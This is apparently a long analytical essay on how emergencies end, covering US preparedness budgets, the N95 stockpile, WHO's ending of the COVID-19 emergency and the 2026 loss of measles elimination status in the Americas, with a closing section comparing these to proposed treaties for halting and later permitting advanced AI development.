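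The phrase "panic and neglect" appears in the title of the World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The report, published less than three years before COVID-19 appeared, warned that another pandemic would come "in the not-too-distant future". The World Bank's press release, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), put the phrase in quotation marks, so it was probably already familiar.

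The group's chair, Peter Sands, wrote on a World Bank blog that it is always easier to find money to respond to an outbreak than to prevent one, because some other health need always promises visible results sooner. Emergency money usually comes on top of the normal budget, and when it runs out, health departments have to compete for regular funding again. Success makes their case harder, because if no outbreak occurs, legislators cannot tell whether their money prevented one.

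Elections make this neglect worse. If a serious epidemic has a 3 per cent chance of starting in any year, an official who serves for four years has an 89 per cent chance of leaving office before one starts. An official who cuts the preparedness budget will therefore probably get the savings without having to answer for the consequences.

### US preparedness grants since 2002

Two American programmes offer a test of whether spending follows this cycle. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme (PHEP) funds state and local health departments, and the Hospital Preparedness Program (HPP) helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. Both received large sums after the anthrax letter attacks of autumn 2001.

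The figures below come from *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* (Homeland Security Today), *FY2013 PHEP Funding* (US Department of Health and Human Services) and *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026). The conversion to 2025 prices uses the US consumer price index and assumes 3 per cent inflation in 2026.

| Fiscal year | Latest crisis | PHEP, $ million | PHEP in 2025 prices | HPP, $ million | HPP in 2025 prices |
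|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | 940 | 1,680 | – | – |
| 2004 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | – | – | 515 | 880 |
| 2013 | H1N1 influenza, 2009 | 584 | 810 | 332 | 460 |
| 2016 | Ebola, 2014–2016 | 651 | 870 | 255 | 340 |
| 2026 | COVID-19, from 2020 | 735 | 710 | 307 | 300 |

The years after the anthrax letters fit the pattern best. By 2016, the Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants had lost almost half their purchasing power, and the Hospital Preparedness Program grants had lost about 60 per cent. Neither H1N1 nor Ebola brought the grants back to their earlier level, so the regular budget rose once and then mostly declined. Congress paid for later emergencies largely through separate, one-off bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* notes that the CDC often receives money this way.

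Since 2016 both programmes have received more dollars, but prices have risen faster. PHEP's budget grew by 13 per cent in ten years but lost almost a fifth of its purchasing power. Inflation can shrink a programme even when Congress doesn't vote to cut it.

The table has gaps, so it might not show any brief rise in 2009 or 2020. The 2013 figures cover only the money awarded to states and cities, which is usually less than the full budget because agencies keep some to run the programme. This difference may explain part of PHEP's apparent recovery by 2016.

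The CDC's overall budget held up better than preparedness grants, most of which the agency administered. Its core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), then rose for two years and levelled off. An opinion article in Truthout, *Underfunding Public Health Is a Decision to Let People Die*, complains that the budget grew by only 11 per cent in a decade after inflation, which may have been too little.

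### When spending should fall

A fall in spending after a crisis is not always neglect. Suppose a country builds new laboratories for $100 million and needs $10 million a year to run them. Once they are finished, spending should fall by 90 per cent. Neglect would begin only if the government stopped paying the $10 million. A country also doesn't need to keep buying vaccine for an outbreak that has ended, and the virus is less dangerous if most people have become immune. Money kept for a future epidemic can't be spent on treating people who have malaria now.

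Even campaigners for higher spending do not ask for a return to the 2002 peak. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) recommends $1 billion for PHEP in 2027, which is a little over half of what the programme received in 2002, after adjusting for inflation.

But the end of one epidemic does not make the next one less likely, unless people have removed its cause. Governments should therefore keep paying the running costs of preparedness, and critics of the cycle are right to object when governments stop. However, budget totals rarely show how much of the money was for building and how much was for upkeep.

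### The masks the stockpile did not replace

The United States keeps a reserve of drugs and medical supplies called the Strategic National Stockpile. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95 respirators, fitted masks that filter out most airborne particles, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by The Daily Wire.

Most of the masks went to the states during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* puts the number at 85 million, while CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* reports two releases totaling 98.5 million. That summer, the manufacturers' trade association urged the government to restock immediately. A federally supported task force also recommended replacing the masks, about 100 million of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile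 of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*.

Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration did so before COVID-19 arrived. By then about 12 million N95s were left, according to *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation. CBS News cites Senate testimony that there were 30 million masks, a figure that probably includes ordinary surgical masks.

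The early delay is easy to excuse, since the H1N1 pandemic left manufacturers with a backlog of two to three years. After that, the stockpile's managers chose to give priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, with a budget of about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). This was reasonable, because hospitals could normally buy their own masks but had no reason to store treatments for anthrax. Former managers also said that the stockpile was not designed to supply the whole country with protective equipment for months.

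The defence is weaker on cost. If an N95 cost a dollar, replacing 100 million would have taken a sixth of one year's budget, or less than 2 per cent of ten years' budgets. Storing the masks and replacing expired ones would have added to the cost, but the managers could probably have afforded at least a partial restock.

Full restocking would still not have prevented the shortage. The government estimated in 2020 that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s in a year. At that rate, 100 million would last about ten days. That supply would have helped in March 2020, when hospital staff were cleaning and reusing masks, but the country also needed factories that could quickly make more.

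Money did not solve the shortages once the pandemic had begun. Nine months in, the stockpile still lacked critical supplies, WHYY's *A revamped Strategic National Stockpile still can’t match the pandemic’s latest surge* reported. The causes included a lack of American factories, trouble with foreign suppliers and overwhelming demand. In an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), some health officials also complained that the stockpile's managers responded too slowly to states' requests.

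For now the government is spending more on the stockpile than before the pandemic. The stockpile's 2026 budget is $1 billion, up from $600 million in 2020, an increase of about 30 per cent after inflation.

### How WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency

WHO's emergency committee met on 4 May 2023 to advise whether COVID-19 was still a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It had to consider whether the disease was an extraordinary event, could endanger other countries by spreading across borders, and might need a coordinated international response. In January the committee had advised keeping the emergency in place, and WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) records that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed.

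By May, deaths and hospital admissions had fallen, most people had some immunity, and the new variants did not seem to cause more severe illness. According to WHO (2023), 82 per cent of adults over 60 had completed their first course of vaccination. The committee expected the virus to keep circulating and changing, but no longer considered this unusual or unexpected. Tedros accepted its advice and ended the emergency.

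WHO still rated the global risk from COVID-19 as high when it ended the emergency. It treated COVID-19 as an established disease that countries would have to manage for the long term, which is closer to control than to elimination. The disease had stopped being an emergency partly because people had got used to it.

Tedros himself pointed out that countries were reporting much less to WHO than before, so some of the apparent decline in illness may have come from poorer surveillance. But the decision did not rest on the reports alone, since widespread immunity was an independent reason to expect fewer deaths.

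Few programmes stopped because of the decision. Vaccines and tests that WHO had listed for emergency use kept their status. COVAX, the scheme that supplied vaccine to poorer countries, was due to continue through 2023. The United States ended its own public health emergency on 11 May, a date it had set before WHO acted (*COVID-19 no longer constitutes a public health emergency*, Contemporary Pediatrics, 2023).

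The greater risk was that governments would take the announcement as permission to stop. The committee said this was not the time to dismantle systems, and WHO's first recommendation to countries was to keep what they had built and avoid "a cycle of panic and neglect". WHO could only recommend this, because it does not control national budgets.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In late March 2025 HHS announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of pandemic-era money administered by the CDC, along with roughly $1 billion in mental health and addiction grants. The largest part, about $8.9 billion, paid for laboratories and disease tracking. Courts blocked the terminations for the states that had sued, but the cases were unresolved at the end of the year.

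HHS had an argument for taking back some of this money, since Congress had provided it for a pandemic that was over. But states were also using it for routine public health work, and the announcement came in the year with the most measles cases since 1991. The director of Maine's public health agency told McKillop and colleagues that uncertainty about funding made it hard to plan.

The president also proposed cutting the CDC's 2026 budget by about half, but Congress refused and gave the agency about $9.2 billion, almost the same as the year before. Even with a steady budget, the CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff in May 2026 than in autumn 2024, a fall of 28 per cent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). In February 2026 the government had also cancelled further CDC grants to states and communities,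 worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Trust for America's Health's *TFAH’s Statement on the Impact of the Loss of CDC Grants* (2026).

The administration has requested $5.485 billion for the CDC's core work in 2027, 41 per cent less than in 2026. Part of that reduction comes from moving some programmes and their funding to other agencies, and Trust for America's Health calculates a cut of 31 per cent after allowing for this. The group campaigns for more public health spending, but its budget figures are close to those of the Congressional Research Service, which does not campaign.

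International aid has shrunk too. The United States dismantled much of its foreign aid system in 2025, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. It then cut its pledge to the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. The fund had wanted $18 billion from all its donors. It received $12.64 billion, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund Board Welcomes Final Eighth Replenishment Outcome of U.S.$12.64 Billion*. Peter Sands, the fund's executive director, now has to manage the shortfall.

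Development banks are expected to fill part of the gap, according to *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). The banks mostly lend, so poor countries may have to repay the cost of work that donors once paid for. Some donors are still giving. In September 2026, Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million to CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases (CEPI, 2026).

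### The Pandemic Fund and the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments created two institutions that could help break the cycle. One is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. It gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. By March 2026, 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion to the fund, which had awarded $1.4 billion (Pandemic Fund, 2026).

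The money is spread thinly across 128 countries, at an average of about $11 million each over three years. Applicants asked for more than six times what was available. The fund says its grants brought in another $10 billion from governments and international partners, but some of them might have spent that money anyway. Donors have also been slower than the fund hoped. In late 2024 it had pledges of $982 million towards a $2 billion target, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

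The other institution is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025. They cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. Developing countries want a guaranteed share of these products in return for their samples and genetic data. Rich countries want to let companies use the genetic sequences anonymously, which would make such a guarantee hard to enforce, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

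Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026. They met again in November, when Ebola had killed nearly 5,000 people, according to Newsbeast's *Ο Έμπολα υπογραμμίζει την επείγουσα ανάγκη για μια συνθήκη για τις πανδημίες*. Even then, they did not reach an agreement. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) now gives May 2027 as the target.

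### The evidence for three remedies

Standing funds are meant to provide money between crises. The Pandemic Fund shows that this can work on a small scale, since it was still approving new projects almost three years after the COVID-19 emergency ended. But standing funds depend on continued political support. The United States has had a dedicated Prevention and Public Health Fund for years, but the administration's 2027 budget proposes to abolish it. Trust for America's Health wants a separate budget category for health defence, but a future Congress could abolish that too.

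Automatic triggers are supposed to release money before an outbreak becomes a crisis. The World Bank tried this with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched after the West African Ebola epidemic. Its insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of them had died outside the country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world. The triggers were strict enough to satisfy investors, but this made them too slow to help contain an outbreak.

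The Pandemic Fund's board must approve any use of its emergency procedures. After WHO declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May, the board approved their use and made up to $220.6 million available. allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026) shows that $175.7 million of this, about 80 per cent, was to come from existing projects. This got money to the outbreak sooner, but much of it had been meant for preparedness. Funding triggered by an emergency needs a separate reserve, so that responding to one emergency doesn't use up the money for preventing the next.

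The World Bank's newer "Day Zero" plan would let countries get money for vaccines and treatments at the first warning signs. Britain supports it, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). Paying earlier should help, but some of the money will go to outbreaks that would have died out anyway, and the plan has no track record yet.

Regular outside reviews are cheaper than either of these. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress, examined PHEP and HPP, which together awarded almost $900 million in 2024. It found that HHS did not adequately track whether states could respond to an emergency, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Report Finds Public Health Emergency Readiness Programs Lack Formal Coordination* (2026). A budget table can't reveal this kind of weakness. McKillop and colleagues count 49 states with written plans for a surge in laboratory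 testing, but a plan does not prove that a laboratory has the staff to carry it out.

A review doesn't guarantee action, though. In 2009 the American government received sound advice to replace its masks, and more than ten years later it had not done so.

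## Taking a declaration back: measles elimination status

A written rule sets out when a country in the Americas stops counting as free of measles, so the experts who review measles control there can do more than advise. Since 2018, Venezuela, Brazil, Canada, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia have lost their measles elimination status under this rule. Only Venezuela and Brazil have regained it.

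### The rule and the people who apply it

Travellers still bring measles into countries that have eliminated it, so elimination status depends on whether the virus then keeps spreading. Under the definition that PAHO's members use, endemic transmission must have stopped for at least 12 months "in the presence of high-quality surveillance" (Michaud, *Measles Elimination Status*, 2026).

*Sustaining measles and rubella elimination through the Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, by Andrus, Santos and other members of the commission that applies the rule, describes one test of that surveillance. Every municipality should report more than two suspected cases per 100,000 people, counting anyone with a fever and a rash. Most of these patients will have something else, but the reports suggest that doctors would notice measles, much as reports of chickenpox suggested that searchers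 would notice smallpox.

To regain elimination status, a country must go at least a year without endemic spread. PAHO's *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission* also requires high vaccination coverage, a fast response to outbreaks and detailed records. In practice countries wait longer. Brazil had gone more than two years without an endemic case when it regained its status, and WHO's European office normally requires three years.

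A country loses its status once a single chain of transmission has lasted 12 months. Throughout the chain, the virus must belong to the same genotype and lineage, genetic groupings that show how closely samples are related. A country can have measles all year round and keep its status, as long as the cases come from separate importations and each resulting outbreak ends within 12 months.

Every country sends the commission an annual report. The commission checks it against case investigations, laboratory results and genetic data, then makes a recommendation to PAHO's director, who decides. If a report has too little data, the commission can classify the country as "indeterminate".

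Two of the eight commissioners are American, including the chair, Jon Andrus, and one is Mexican. The later smallpox commissions usually left out nationals of the country under review, which is the safer practice. This commission found against both the United States and Mexico.

### Why the target is 95 per cent

Suppose that one measles case would infect *R* other people if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, the case infects *R*(1 − *p*) people on average. An outbreak dies out when this number is below one, so *p* has to be greater than

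1 − 1/*R*.

Michaud puts *R* for measles at 12 to 18, higher than for almost any other disease. Between 91.7 and 94.4 per cent of people must therefore be immune to prevent sustained spread, and health authorities aim to vaccinate 95 per cent.

That target leaves little margin. Two doses of vaccine prevent about 97 per cent of infections, so 95 per cent coverage makes about 92 per cent of people immune. This is enough if *R* is 12, but if *R* is 18, coverage would have to be about 97 per cent. Older people who had measles as children add some immunity.

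A national average can also hide places where the virus spreads easily. In a country of 100 equally sized towns, 95 with 97 per cent coverage and five with 57 per cent, average coverage is 95 per cent. If *R* is 15 and people mix mostly within their own town, a case in a well-vaccinated town infects fewer than one other person, while one in the other five infects nearly seven.

Coverage in the United States is uneven in this way. Among children entering kindergarten in 2025, it ranged from 75.2 per cent in Idaho to 98.9 per cent in West Virginia, and only ten states reached 95 per cent. In three rural counties in north-eastern Utah, more than 16 per cent of kindergartners lacked their measles vaccines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utah marks a year of battling measles* (2026). If everyone in those counties were protected at the same rate as the kindergartners, each case would infect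 nearly three others.

Health departments can make up for low vaccination coverage for a while by responding quickly. Andrus and colleagues count more than 300 importations of measles into the Americas between 2010 and 2020. Most countries contained the outbreaks even as vaccination coverage fell. Fewer than one importation in 100 led to lasting spread, but with about 30 importations a year, one was likely to do so eventually.

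### Losses and recoveries from 2018 to 2025

PAHO verified the Americas as free of endemic measles in 2016, and the commission that had examined the evidence then disbanded. According to Andrus and colleagues, many health authorities thought their work on measles was finished, and nobody had fully recognised how much support countries would need to stay free of it. In 2017, imported measles started an outbreak in Venezuela that spread to Brazil. Venezuela lost its elimination status in July 2018.

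PAHO set up a new commission in January 2019, and Brazil lost its elimination status the next month. The commission had to meet 15 times in its first two years. Its members now argue that it should continue at least until the world reaches a global target for eliminating measles and rubella. Governments have not yet set that target.

The United States nearly lost its elimination status in 2019 because of an outbreak that began in under-vaccinated communities in and around New York City. Officials there declared an emergency, made vaccination compulsory and introduced fines. The outbreak ended shortly before the one-year mark, when the country would have lost its status.

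In Europe, the United Kingdom, Greece, Albania and the Czech Republic lost their elimination status in the same year. The UK regained it but lost it again in 2026, according to HeadTopics' *United States and Mexico lose measles elimination status*. Spain has also lost its status recently.

Canada lost its elimination status because of an outbreak that started in New Brunswick in October 2024 and spread across the country. When PAHO withdrew Canada's status in November 2025, the Americas lost their regional status too, because a region loses its status if measles is endemic in even one of its countries (PAHO, 2025). Canada declared the outbreak over on 19 October 2026, after more than 6,400 infections.

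| Country | Status lost | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | July 2018 | Regained in 2023 |
| Brazil | February 2019 | Regained in November 2024; last endemic case in June 2022 |
| United Kingdom | 2019 | Regained, then lost again in 2026 |
| Canada | November 2025 | Outbreak over; PAHO to review the evidence in 2027 |
| United States, Mexico, Bolivia | November 2026 | Each must stop transmission for at least 12 months |

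### The decision on the United States

PAHO dated the start of the American chain of transmission to 20 January 2025, at the start of a large outbreak in Texas, and Mexico's to 1 February. If the American chain was unbroken, the United States reached the 12-month limit on 20 January 2026. PAHO's *Measles elimination status in the United States and Mexico* (2026) announced a special meeting for 13 April to examine both countries. In March, PAHO's *Update on the review of measles elimination status* (2026) announced that the review would move to the commission's regular meeting in November, partly because American health authorities were still analysing virus genomes.

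The Texas outbreak lasted from January to August 2025 and caused 762 cases, according to New Kerala's *Measles Surges Across Americas, Threatening Hard-Won Elimination Status*. That was too short for the country to lose its elimination status, so the commission had to decide whether the same virus had kept spreading elsewhere in the United States.

Interviews with patients could not settle this. Measles takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a year-long chain has around 26 links. KFF Health News' *Anguished Parents. Doctors in Tears. Utah's Long Measles Outbreak Takes a Toll* cites a genetic analysis suggesting that the true number of cases in 2025 could have been 6.5 times the known number. If health workers knew of only one case in six or seven, they had almost no chance of finding every link.

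Genomes can link measles cases even when the people infected between them never saw a doctor. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared a virus from the first days of the Texas outbreak with one collected in Utah in May 2026. Only 12 of nearly 16,000 genetic letters differed, so the viruses were clearly closely related. But this does not prove that measles spread continuously within the United States. The same lineage was also spreading in Canada and Mexico, so the virus could have died out in the United States and come back with a traveller.

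Utah's outbreak made this objection less important. It began on 20 June 2025, and by the following June it had infected more than 680 people in 22 of the state's 29 counties. In August, scientists at Utah's public health laboratory reported that a single strain had circulated there for more than a year and caused over 600 cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *US Loses Measles-Free Status After 26 Years As Death Toll Hits 10* (2026). Their study had not yet been peer reviewed. If they are right, Utah's outbreak met the test on its own five months before the commission's review, whether or not the virus came directly from Texas. Travellers could have reintroduced the same strain to Utah too, but this is less plausible in a place where people kept falling ill.

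The commission met from 10 to 13 November. Yeni Şafak's *US Reportedly Loses Measles-Elimination Status* (2026) reports that the commission set aside infections linked to international travel and examined whether the outbreaks in different states were connected. It also had two American analyses, one by the CDC and one by an independent group of experts, according to Maxmen's *US has lost measles elimination status, global health authorities say*. The CDC's report is confidential, but a source told Reuters that the agency itself had found 12 months of continuous transmission (The Korea Times' *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026)).

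PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, accepted the commission's recommendation and announced the decision on 17 November. He said elimination was "not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf", according to Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026). The United States had left WHO in January but remained a member of PAHO, so the commission kept its role there.

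Reports of the American toll differ, mainly because they cover different periods and because the CDC's count of deaths is lower than the states'.

| Source of the count | Period | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 2025 | 2,289 | 3 |
| CDC | 2026, to 12 November | 5,412 | 6 |
| State health departments | 2026, to mid-November | – | 10 |
| Maxmen | Both years | Over 8,000 | 13 |

The CDC's figures add up to about 7,700 cases. Three people died in 2025 and states have reported ten deaths in 2026, for a total of 13, though Global News' *U.S., Mexico both lose their measles elimination statuses* (2026) gives 11 for the two years. Seven of the 2026 deaths were in Pennsylvania, two in Wisconsin and one in New York. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested in August that Pennsylvania's first two deaths might be fabricated. The state replied that both people had tested positive for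 measles before they died.

All of these counts are much higher than in the last decade of secure elimination. When experts reviewed the country's status in 2011, they found fewer than one case a year per 10 million people. In 2026 there were about 160 cases per 10 million.

Mexico and Bolivia lost their status on the same day, though both said they were already gaining control of measles. Bolivia's health minister reported that cases had fallen by 83 per cent during the year, and Mexico said it had given more than 40.9 million doses of vaccine. By 13 November 2026, countries across the Americas had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths that year, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

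### Who was to blame

Nearly everyone agrees that the virus spread because too many people were unvaccinated, but they disagree about whether the Trump administration made this worse. Its spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, blamed gaps in vaccination that had opened years earlier.

The dates support her account of how the outbreak began. Vaccination had been declining since the COVID-19 pandemic, and the date PAHO gives for the start of the chain of transmission happens to be the day President Trump took office. Canada, which had a very different government, also lost its status.

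But countries lose their status for failing to stop a chain of transmission within a year, and that year fell entirely under the new administration. Critics say the administration cut millions of dollars from state programmes for vaccinating children and ended funding for research on why people refuse vaccines. Kennedy had led an anti-vaccine organisation before he took office. Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, accused him of promoting antibiotics and steroids that do not work against measles.

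It is hard to say whether a better federal response would have ended the chain in time. Strong measures worked in New York in 2019, but that outbreak was concentrated in a few close-knit communities. By early 2026, Utah's health officials had stopped trying to contain every infection and were only trying to limit the harm. Leisha Nolen, the state epidemiologist, said they no longer had control over the outbreak.

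*US and Mexico lose long-standing measles elimination status* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that after PAHO's decision, Kennedy wrote that he recommended the measles vaccine and would work to regain the country's status. The CDC said it had provided about $100 million in extra funding to fight measles and other vaccine-preventable diseases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated that the outbreaks of the past two years had already cost roughly $125 million.

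### Whether revocable status works

A country that loses the status has to submit a plan for correcting the problem, but PAHO can't impose formal penalties such as fines or travel restrictions. Before the decision, CDC director Erica Schwartz told Reuters that her agency would go on doing "the same exact thing" if the country lost its status. Afterwards she said that vaccination, not the designation, protects Americans. She is right, but the designation is meant to show whether enough people are vaccinated and whether health departments can stop outbreaks.

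This is a slow way to find out whether elimination has been lost. PAHO announced its decision 22 months after the chain of transmission began and almost ten months after the 12-month limit passed. About 70 per cent of the cases the CDC counted over the two years were in 2026, so most of the harm came after the limit or close to it. The decision could have been made seven months earlier, at the April meeting, but with less genetic evidence.

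The country under review caused some of the delay. KFF Health News reports that a team led by the geneticist Bronwyn MacInnis had sequenced about 1,000 measles samples and had been sending the results to the CDC since December 2025. The CDC published none of these sequences until late March, when it posted eight. By 1 April it had posted another 154. One scientist said publication should take a couple of weeks.

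Withdrawing the status sooner would have a drawback too. Under a six-month limit, the United States would have lost its status in 2019 over an outbreak it went on to stop. A better solution is to give warnings before the limit, as PAHO did. In March 2025 it said the region's status was at risk, as CBS News' *Americas at risk of losing measles elimination status, U.N. agency warns* reported. That November the commission classified American elimination as "sustained with major concerns". Neither warning got nearly as much attention as the loss itself.

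The rule also measures how long one chain of transmission lasts, not how many people fall ill. A country would keep its status after several large outbreaks of ten months each but lose it after one small outbreak that lasted a year. A government that investigates few cases might benefit, because gaps in its records could make one long chain look like several short ones. The commission tries to prevent this by judging the quality of surveillance. But neither the United States nor Canada uses PAHO's recommended definition of a suspected case, so the commission has to rely more on evidence that health workers have actively searched for measles.

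Brazil is the usual example of a country that recovered after losing its status. Brazilian officials worked with the commission, which visited the country and told them what evidence was missing. In November 2023 the commission still classified Brazil as "pending", and Andrus and colleagues say that Brazil accepted this and knew what it had to do before the next meeting. They are describing their own work, so their praise should be treated with some caution. Brazil had 20,901 cases in 2019, the year it lost its status, and did not record its last endemic case until June 2022. By then the pandemic had kept people apart for long periods, which probably also helped to stop measles. The new government that the commission praised took office only after that last case. The review may have improved Brazil's vaccination and surveillance, but there is little evidence that losing the status ended the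 outbreak.

Canada is a similar case. Its outbreak was already declining when the country lost its elimination status, so the outbreak might have ended at about the same time anyway. Isaac Bogoch, a Canadian infectious disease specialist, warned that Canada would be at risk even if it regained its status, because some communities remain under-vaccinated (HeadTopics' *United States Loses Measles Elimination Status After Year of Sustained Transmission* (2026)).

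The stronger argument for the system is that it makes failure hard to deny. PAHO had set the 12-month limit before the outbreak began, and it could postpone the meeting but not the deadline. The American government, which had just left WHO, did not contest the finding, and its health secretary publicly promised to regain the status. Journalists around the world reported the loss, and the other countries that PAHO reviews could see that even its most powerful member had to meet the same test. This puts pressure on officials who could otherwise easily present each outbreak as a separate local problem, though it does not itself get children vaccinated.

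PAHO expected the American plan within weeks of the decision. Even if the United States had stopped transmission that day, it could not have qualified again before November 2027. Venezuela and Brazil each took about five years to regain their status, and at that pace the United States would regain its status in about 2031.

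## What carries over to advanced AI and what does not

PAHO's members had a written test for losing measles elimination status, but there is no agreed test for when the acute risk from AI has ended. Since MIRI's 2017 post, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have suggested ways governments might restrict AI development and later lift the restrictions.

### Proposed exit terms

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies have already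 passed the proposed limit.

The treaty would have no expiry date. Its members would meet to review it every three years, but amendments would need consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an amendment to end the halt. Any country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force to stop it.

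The article on duration contains no test for ending the halt, but Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions elsewhere. Researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a years-long record of success, and experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project should be developing AI cautiously. The proposal leaves open how many years would be enough and which experts would have to agree.

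The draft is more precise about a narrower danger, a dangerous project in one country. If members attack a country's AI facilities to stop such a project, they must stop attacking when the coalition certifies that the work has ended or when the country verifiably gives up its chips. An attacking government may also stop when it decides the threat is over. The coalition could thus certify that one country's project has ended, much as PAHO can verify that one country has eliminated measles, without a test for the danger worldwide.

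*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same team, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI.

| Scenario | How it might end |
|---|---|
| Governments agree on a global halt | They lift it once they have "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, which could take years, decades or centuries |
| The US government races to build superintelligence | It uses its lead to control AI development elsewhere; what happens next is an open question |
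| Private companies continue with little regulation | One country or company gains control, defensive technology makes other AI systems harmless, or governments reach an agreement they can verify |
| Countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage | No clear end; they might negotiate an agreement |

Barnett and Scher would count a low continuing existential risk from AI as victory, which is close to Ord's existential security. They doubt that either of the last two scenarios would clearly lead to that outcome. They favour a halt, but they admit that researchers do not yet have even a theoretical plan for solving the technical problems that keep a halt from ending.

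Treaties on other dangers have the same gap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke proposes limiting the computing power used for training for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the member countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. Finke's limit would lapse by default unless countries agreed to extend it, whereas MIRI's would continue unless the council agreed to change it. The dispute over the smallpox stocks suggests that the default could decide the outcome.

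### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence could do harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

Suppose that superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Building it immediately would increase their expected lifespan if the chance that it killed everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year assumption, and would fall to 33 per cent if life expectancy rose only to 60 years.

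This compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. If safety research lowers the risk over time, a delay may be worthwhile. In Bostrom's basic model, one person in 40 dies in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, another year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

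Counting future generations would change the answer, because it would make the loss *L* from a mistake much larger in the earlier comparison of early and late declarations, while the harm from waiting would stay about the same. Bostrom leaves this question for later work but notes his earlier finding that very long delays could be justified if future people count.

### The steps compared

| Step | Precedent | Nearest AI equivalent | Where the likeness fails |
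|---|---|---|---|
| End state | No smallpox infections anywhere | No AI system able to destroy civilisation, or reliable control of any that can | Nobody has agreed how to measure either |
| Evidence | Searches for cases, checked by outsiders | Incident reports and tests of AI models | There is no agreed definition of a case |
| Waiting period | 42 days for Ebola; two years for smallpox | Finke's five-year limit | AI has no incubation period from which to calculate a wait |
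| Leftovers | Virus samples, warheads and uranium | Copies of models, AI chips and published methods | People can copy a model without removing the original |
| Stand-down | Ending smallpox vaccination | Raising or lifting a limit on training | Companies and countries may gain by moving before their rivals |
| Revocation | Loss of measles elimination status | A new halt | Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it |

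### Evidence without an agreed case

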